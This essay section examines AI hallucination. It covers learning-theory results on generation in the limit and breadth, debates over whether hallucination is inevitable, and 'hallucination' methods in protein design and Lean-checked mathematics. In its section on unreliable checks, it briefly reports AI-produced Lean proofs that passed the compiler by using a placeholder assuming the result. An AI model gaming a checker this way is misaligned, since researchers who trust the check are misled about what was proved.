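There is less evidence about what users want. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), examined the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots and found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty. A model trained on such ratings would learn to sound sure. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had about 400 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine used phrases like "I'm not sure,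 but", people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, but their own answers were more accurate. People may therefore prefer answers that help them less. Both studies dealt with hedged answers, so they don't show how many outright refusals people would accept in exchange for fewer errors.

### Validity and breadth

A quiz fixes the questions in advance, but a model that writes freely can also avoid errors by narrowing what it writes about. The model that only repeats old lunch posts is an extreme case. Computer scientists have studied the more interesting problem of a model that has to keep producing new, true statements.

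In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan describe the problem as a game. They define a "language" as any infinite set of strings, which we can think of as all the valid things a model might write.

1. An adversary secretly picks the true language, K, from an infinite list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The algorithm knows the list but not the choice.
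2. The adversary reveals the strings of K one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal every one.
3. After each new string, the algorithm outputs a string that the adversary has not yet revealed. Nobody tells the algorithm whether its output was valid.

Write S_t for the strings revealed by step t and o_t for the algorithm's output. The algorithm generates in the limit if there is some step t* such that

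$$o_t \in K \setminus S_t \quad \text{for every } t \geq t^*$$

In other words, it makes only a finite number of errors and then never makes another.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can do this for any such list. The result was surprising because E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that for many lists no algorithm can identify the true language, even with unlimited time. An algorithm can therefore learn to produce only valid strings without learning what makes a string valid.

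The method is simple if we ignore computation time. A candidate is consistent if it contains every string revealed so far. It is critical if it also lies inside every consistent candidate earlier on the list. At step t, the algorithm finds the last critical candidate among the first t and outputs a new string from it.

To see why this works, suppose K is 50th on the list. If one of the first 49 candidates lacks some string of K, the adversary will eventually reveal that string and rule the candidate out. After a finite number of steps, all surviving earlier candidates contain K, so K is critical. From then on, any critical candidate later on the list must be contained in K. The algorithm therefore always chooses from K or a part of K, and every string it outputs is valid.

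An algorithm that never makes an error may still draw its outputs from a very small part of the true language. Suppose the candidate languages are the set of all integers and, for each n, the set of integers from −n upwards. An algorithm that always outputs a positive integer higher than any it has seen will never make an error, but if the true language is all the integers, it will never produce a negative one. Failing to cover the full range of valid outputs is called mode collapse.

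In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas asked whether an algorithm can avoid both problems. They required breadth, meaning that the strings the algorithm can output eventually match the unseen part of K exactly. The algorithm hallucinates if it can output a string outside K, and it loses breadth if it can't output some unseen string in K. They proved that for most lists of candidates, no algorithm in a large class, including models that predict the next token, can achieve this.

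The whole numbers show why. Suppose an algorithm did achieve breadth. The adversary starts by revealing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The true set might be the numbers from 0 upwards, so the algorithm must eventually settle on exactly that set. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the algorithm settles on the numbers from −1 upwards. Next it reveals −2, and so on forever. The adversary eventually reveals every whole number, so the true set is all of them. Yet the algorithm keeps settling on sets that lack infinitely many of them.

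The example fails a condition that Dana Angluin identified in 1980. Breadth requires every candidate to have a finite set of strings that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. The set of all integers has no such finite set, because any finite collection of integers has a lowest member, and the candidate that starts at that number contains the whole collection.

Negative examples remove the difficulty. If the adversary must also reveal which numbers are not in K, the algorithm can start with every number in its range and remove those that the examples rule out. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that with such examples an algorithm can achieve both validity and breadth for any list. They suggest that post-training can supply negative examples, since it provides feedback on which of a model's outputs were wrong. Such examples would help less with arbitrary facts. Learning that somebody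 wasn't born on 10 September still leaves 364 possible dates, and it doesn't narrow down anyone else's birthday.

Later work softened the result by measuring how much breadth an algorithm must lose. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Fan Wei measured the share of the true language that an algorithm produces over the whole game. The original algorithm's share can be zero, but they built another that also stops making errors and always has a share above zero. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary can take at least half of the strings by revealing the first unused one at every turn. Further work showed that an algorithm can reach this limit.

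The game is very different from a conversation with a chatbot. It lasts forever, the adversary is as unhelpful as the rules allow, and the theorems don't give a hallucination rate after any particular amount of training. The algorithm also chooses its own subject, so it can stick to safe strings, such as high numbers. When a user asks a chatbot for a stranger's birthday, the user has chosen the subject, and the only safe reply is "I don't know", which the game doesn't allow.

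### Is hallucination inevitable?

People cite several results, including the loss of breadth, when they call hallucination inevitable. The best known is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), where Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argue that every language model will hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version but argue that it has little practical importance.

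In their setting, a language model is any computer program that takes a text and returns a text. Each input s has a nonempty set F(s) of acceptable outputs. A model hallucinates on s if its output isn't in F(s). The theorem is that for some choice of F, every possible model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs.

We can build such an F with a diagonal argument, a technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Every program is a finite piece of text, so we can number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and number the inputs the same way. For input 1, we declare the output of program 1 unacceptable. For input 2, we declare the outputs of programs 1 and 2 unacceptable, and for input 100, those of programs 1 to 100. Everything else is acceptable, so every input has plenty of good answers. But program 100 is wrong on input 100 and every later input, and every other program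 is likewise wrong from its own number onwards.

The proof is correct, but it defines the truth, F, specifically so that every program gets it wrong, which means no program could compute F. Nothing suggests that birthdays or lunches work like that. The theorem also has to treat abstention oddly, because a program that always replies "I don't know" is somewhere on the list, so F makes that reply unacceptable for infinitely many inputs. OpenAI's preprint counts abstention as valid, so its program with a list and a calculator never hallucinates. The two claims don't conflict, because they define hallucination differently.

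Suzuki and colleagues also object that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. This objection holds even if abstaining counts as an error. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the others wrongly makes infinitely many errors, but users will encounter one only about once in a million questions.

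They prove that training can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, given enough good data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They make no assumptions about grammar, meaning or the pattern of the truth, so the result holds even in the world that the diagonal argument constructs. They compare it to Shannon's coding theorem, the basis of digital communication, which also permits errors as long as their probability can be made as small as needed. They accept that how small the probability must be depends on the application.

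Because the theorem is so general, "enough data" is a demanding condition. If the truth may follow no pattern, a model can learn the answer to a question only by seeing it. On the lunch website, after a million posts there is a 50% chance that the next one reports a new lunch, and after ten million the chance is about 0.1%. The singleton rate also falls, which lowers Kalai and Vempala's minimum hallucination rate.

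Suzuki and colleagues put Kalai and Vempala's result outside their scope, wrongly describing it as a case where the training data and the real world have different distributions. In the theorem, the training data is a fair sample from the same source, and the model hallucinates because the sample is finite. The two results are compatible, since one describes what happens with a given amount of data and the other what happens as the amount grows without limit.

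More data doesn't help a model learn a birthday that nobody has written down. But the model loses almost nothing by abstaining, because a guess is very unlikely to be right.

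## Guesses that can be checked: from protein design to mathematics

A model that never wrote anything new would avoid falsehoods, but it would never discover anything. Kalai and Vempala ask how inventing a book title differs from generating an inequality such as 17 < 124,398, when nobody has written either one before. They answer that people know they can make up the inequality, as long as the mathematics is right, but not the title. The inequality follows systematically from the rules of arithmetic, while the existence of a particular book is arbitrary. They think today's models may be able to represent this distinction, because other researchers have found signs that models can detect when they are hallucinating.

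The two guesses also need different checks. Anyone can confirm the inequality with pencil and paper, but confirming that a book exists means finding a record of it.

Many scientific problems are more like the inequality. Nobody can work out the answer directly, but it follows from the laws of physics or logic. A model can therefore learn to guess better than chance, and a test can pick out the good guesses. The best case for calling hallucination useful comes from problems like these.

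### Running a protein network backwards

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A neural network called trRosetta predicts the shape from the sequence. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) used trRosetta to search for new sequences that it predicted would fold into a definite shape.

The idea for the protein method came from Google's DeepDream, which takes a network that recognizes, for example, faces and adjusts an image until the network recognizes a face in it more strongly. People often call the resulting images hallucinations because they don't show any actual face.

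1. Generate a random chain of 100 amino acids.
2. Have trRosetta predict the distance and orientation between every pair of amino acids in the chain. For a random chain these predictions are blurry, because hardly any random chains fold.
3. Replace one randomly chosen amino acid and predict again.
4. Keep the change if the predictions become sharper. Sometimes keep a change that makes them blurrier, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
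5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 20,000 times, then convert the final predictions into a three-dimensional model.

The measure of sharpness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the predicted probabilities P with a background Q that reflects only general facts, such as the length of the chain. For the distance d between one pair of amino acids, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_d P(d)\,\ln\frac{P(d)}{Q(d)}$$

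If the background gave ten distances equal probability, a prediction that did the same would score 0, and one that gave a single distance all the probability would score ln 10, or about 2.3. The search therefore looks for sequences that produce confident predictions, whether or not the confidence is justified.

Anishchenko and colleagues ran the search from 2,000 random starting points and got 2,000 designs, with sequences unrelated to those of natural proteins. They ordered synthetic genes for 129 of the designs and tried to produce the proteins in bacteria. Twenty-seven (21%) yielded well-behaved proteins whose measurements were consistent with the predicted shapes. They determined the detailed structures of three, one after altering its surface. The typical deviations from the computer models ranged from 1.8 to 3.7 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter), which they considered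 a close match.

The other 102 designs failed, even though the network's confidence in many of them was just as high. Still, one in five is a high success rate for sequences that started as random letters. The guesses could be this good because all proteins fold according to the same physics, so natural proteins contain information about new ones. Knowing other people's birthdays, by contrast, doesn't help a model guess a stranger's. The designs were also more regular than natural proteins and looked more like proteins designed by human experts, which suggests that the network had learned general rules of folding.

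### Protein design in 2026

Much of the later work has been on binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that older, physics-based methods generally had success rates below 1% or 0.01%, depending on the target, so researchers had to screen huge numbers of designs. In *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft*, Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas (2025) report success rates of 10 to 100% for BindCraft, a hallucination method that uses the structure predictor AlphaFold2.

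Lin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, describe two weaknesses of hallucination methods. These methods optimize a design against a structure predictor whose predictions may not match laboratory results, and they are slow because they run the predictor repeatedly. The team's own program, Genie 3, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a structure remains. It was faster than BindCraft and did better in computer tests. The team made eight of its designs to bind a Nipah virus protein, and one did.

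Language models can now run these programs. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave two Anthropic models a 16,000-word guide to designing binders. The models researched each target, installed and ran open-source design programs, and chose 30 designs per target in each session, with no human input into design decisions. Two outside laboratories tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound, and the models found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Of the designs the models had ranked first, 49% bound. These results show only binding, because nobody determined the proteins' structures or tested whether the proteins have a useful effect.

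### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can check some guesses without a laboratory. People write proofs as code in the programming language Lean, and the computer checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave language models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, already translated into Lean. A model could write a proof or a disproof, test it, and revise it until the checker accepted it or the model had spent $50.

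Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the conjectures, or 30%. AlphaProof Nexus, an earlier and much more elaborate system, had resolved 44. The conjectures Claude resolved cost $10 each on average, not counting the failed attempts. If all 345 failed attempts used their full $50, each resolved conjecture cost about $127 in total, which is still very little for a new theorem.

Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians. For a harder test, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 of the most interesting open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and allowed $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. If GPT-6 Astra used its full budget, each solution cost about $10,200.

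The automatic check matters because most attempted proofs are wrong, and Lean can reject the faulty ones without taking up a mathematician's time. In an earlier project, an AI system screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and human experts evaluated its solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the project addressed 13 of the problems, five with solutions that seemed new and eight with solutions already in the literature. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), only 6.5% of the 200 candidate solutions that the experts graded were "meaningfully correct".

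Some checkers score a guess instead of just passing or failing it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, in which a language model modifies computer programs and an evaluator runs and scores them. The model then modifies the higher-scoring programs. A guess that doesn't solve the problem can still be useful, because the next attempt can build on it.

### The arithmetic of repeated guesses

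If each guess succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k guesses is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If p is 0.01, a single guess is wrong 99% of the time, but the chance that at least one guess is right rises quickly with the number of guesses.

| Guesses | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 |
| 69 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.634 |
| 500 | 0.993 |

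If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, 500 guesses will include five right answers on average. Someone who can't tell which are right is no better off than with a single guess. A reliable check lets them keep the right answers and discard the rest.

A check also lowers the threshold for guessing, because a wrong guess then costs only as much as the test. If a success is worth V and each test costs c, a guess is worth making whenever its chance of being right is greater than c/V. A discovery worth $100,000 would justify a $100 test of any guess with more than a one in a thousand chance of being right.

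The formula assumes that every guess has the same chance of success and that guesses succeed or fail independently. Real guesses often fail together. If each of Shanehsazzadeh's designs had an independent 27% chance of binding, 90 designs in a row would fail less than once in a trillion tries. Yet all 90 designs targeting a bacterial protein called MBP failed, while 72 of 90 targeting the human receptor TREM2 succeeded. The models could evidently guess well for TREM2 but not for MBP, and another 90 guesses of the same kind might not have helped.

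Adamczewski's results show the same effect, with easy conjectures resolved early and harder ones left over. If every conjecture had an equal chance of being resolved with each dollar spent, quadrupling the budget would have raised the share resolved from 30% to 76%. When Adamczewski raised the limit to $200 on a random sample of 100 conjectures, the best model, the newer Claude Fable 5, resolved only 44%.

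### Expensive and unreliable checks

If each guess succeeds with probability p and each test costs c, finding one success costs c/p on average. At a 1% success rate, that is about $1,000 with a $10 test and $1 billion with a $10 million clinical trial. Researchers therefore use cheap tests to choose which guesses to put through expensive ones.

Computer scores may miss the most important failures. In Shanehsazzadeh's experiment, they helped to pick out the better designs for a given target. But only laboratory tests showed which targets the models had failed on, because the median scores for the three least successful targets were 0.68 to 0.70, close to the 0.72 for two targets that yielded many binders.

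An unreliable check can be worse than an expensive one. If five of 500 guesses are right, a check that accepts all five but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones will let through about 25 wrong guesses, so only 17% of the accepted guesses will be right. Making more guesses doesn't improve that percentage. If the check accepts only 0.1% of the wrong guesses, about 91% of the accepted ones will be right. The check has to be more accurate when right answers are rarer.

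Even a proof that compiles in Lean can be invalid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result without proving it. Adamczewski's checker blocks this by allowing only Lean's three standard axioms, and it also checks that the model proved the original statement and not an easier one. But no proof checker can verify that the statement means what the mathematician intended. When Adamczewski ran a second checker on Claude's proofs, the total fell from 147 to 144, mainly because five conjectures had defective Lean versions.

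Laboratory tests can also be wrong. The two laboratories that tested Claude's protein designs got different initial results for 136 of the 1,235 designs they both measured, or 11%.

### Why this doesn't work for most arbitrary facts

A model guessing a stranger's birthday has only 365 dates to try (ignoring leap years). If it tried them all, it would hit the right one, but it couldn't tell from the guesses alone which one that was. Someone could check each guess against a birth register, but they could simply look up the date there, so the guesses would save no work.

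Even an arbitrary fact is worth guessing repeatedly when somebody or something can recognize the answer but won't or can't supply it. If a phone's passcode is its owner's birthday, a thief can find it by trying every date, which is one reason phones limit the number of attempts. A person who has half forgotten a song may recognize the title as soon as they see it.

Adamczewski and Bloom say a problem has a "generator–verifier gap" when its solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The passcode has such a gap, but the birthday in the register doesn't. They point out that most open problems in mathematics also lack one in the usual sense, because they ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object, such as a graph, that a short program could test. Writing the proof in Lean makes it checkable, but a model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it.

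### Dreams, fiction and ideas

Other defenses of hallucination don't depend on a formal check. Karpathy wrote that hallucination is all language models do, and called them "dream machines". In his description, the prompt starts a dream, the model's hazy memory of its training documents shapes it, and the result is usually useful. This is a good reminder that developers can't simply remove a separate part of the model that makes things up, but it doesn't make the false outputs useful.

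The economist Tyler Cowen argued more directly for hallucination in the Marginal Revolution post *What is an optimum degree of LLM hallucination?*. Cowen would like a dial that could be set to no hallucination for fact-checking and to more for poetry, life advice and inspiration. Until that exists, he does not want a model that hallucinates less, because the errors suggest ideas and alternative models of the world.

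Developers have a setting called temperature, which controls how often a program picks less likely words. It isn't the dial Cowen wants, because a program that always picks the most likely word can still make up a birthday.

A novelist can give a character the birthday 10 September without misleading anyone. An author can also invent a title for a new book, but the same invented title would be a falsehood in a bibliography, because a bibliography presents its entries as facts about the world.

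Ideas are harder to judge. Cowen compares ChatGPT's answers to comments on a blog, many of them wrong but informative as a group, and follows up on the good ones. But Cowen admits to being in a "very special position", because a research assistant checks facts in the books, other people review the columns, and blog readers catch mistakes. Cowen's experience is therefore some evidence that errors can stimulate an expert who expects them, but weak evidence about how they affect a reader who accepts an answer without question.

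Most of the benefit doesn't require the model to deceive anyone, either. A model could introduce the same idea with "What if" and inspire Cowen just as much. The exception is Cowen's interest in what the world would look like if it matched the statistics of text. For example, when Claude credited Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write, the error hinted at how closely the model associated his name with that field. But readers can learn this only if they already know the answer is wrong.

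### Does the word still mean anything?

One objection to these defenses is that they stretch "hallucination" to cover any new output. Kalai and Vempala quote a dictionary that defines it as a plausible but false or misleading response from an AI algorithm. Neither a protein that folds as predicted nor a correct proof is false or misleading. A design that fails in the laboratory isn't a hallucination in this sense either, unless someone had already claimed that it worked.

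The protein researchers chose the word "hallucination" by analogy with DeepDream. GeekWire's *Univ of Washington deep learning researchers hallucinate protein designs from scratch* quotes Anishchenko as saying that the new proteins are "just what a computer dreams up". The term has since become the name of a technique in their field. Lin and colleagues use it for methods that optimize a sequence against a structure predictor, and they contrast it with diffusion, which can produce proteins that are just as new. So even protein designers don't apply "hallucination" to everything new that a computer produces, and the shared name doesn't make their technique's success an argument for inventing court cases.

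The defenders are right that discoveries and falsehoods both require a model to produce things that were not in its training data. Making a model more cautious could therefore prevent some discoveries if it also made the model propose fewer ideas. But developers don't have to choose one level of caution for every task. The same model can try hundreds of proofs when a checker is running and still answer "I don't know" when someone asks for a stranger's birthday.

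Failed guesses can also be useful once a test has identified them. Shanehsazzadeh published the results for all 1,320 designs, including the 966 that didn't bind, so that other researchers can use them to improve the computer scores, which had been little help in predicting which designs would fail.
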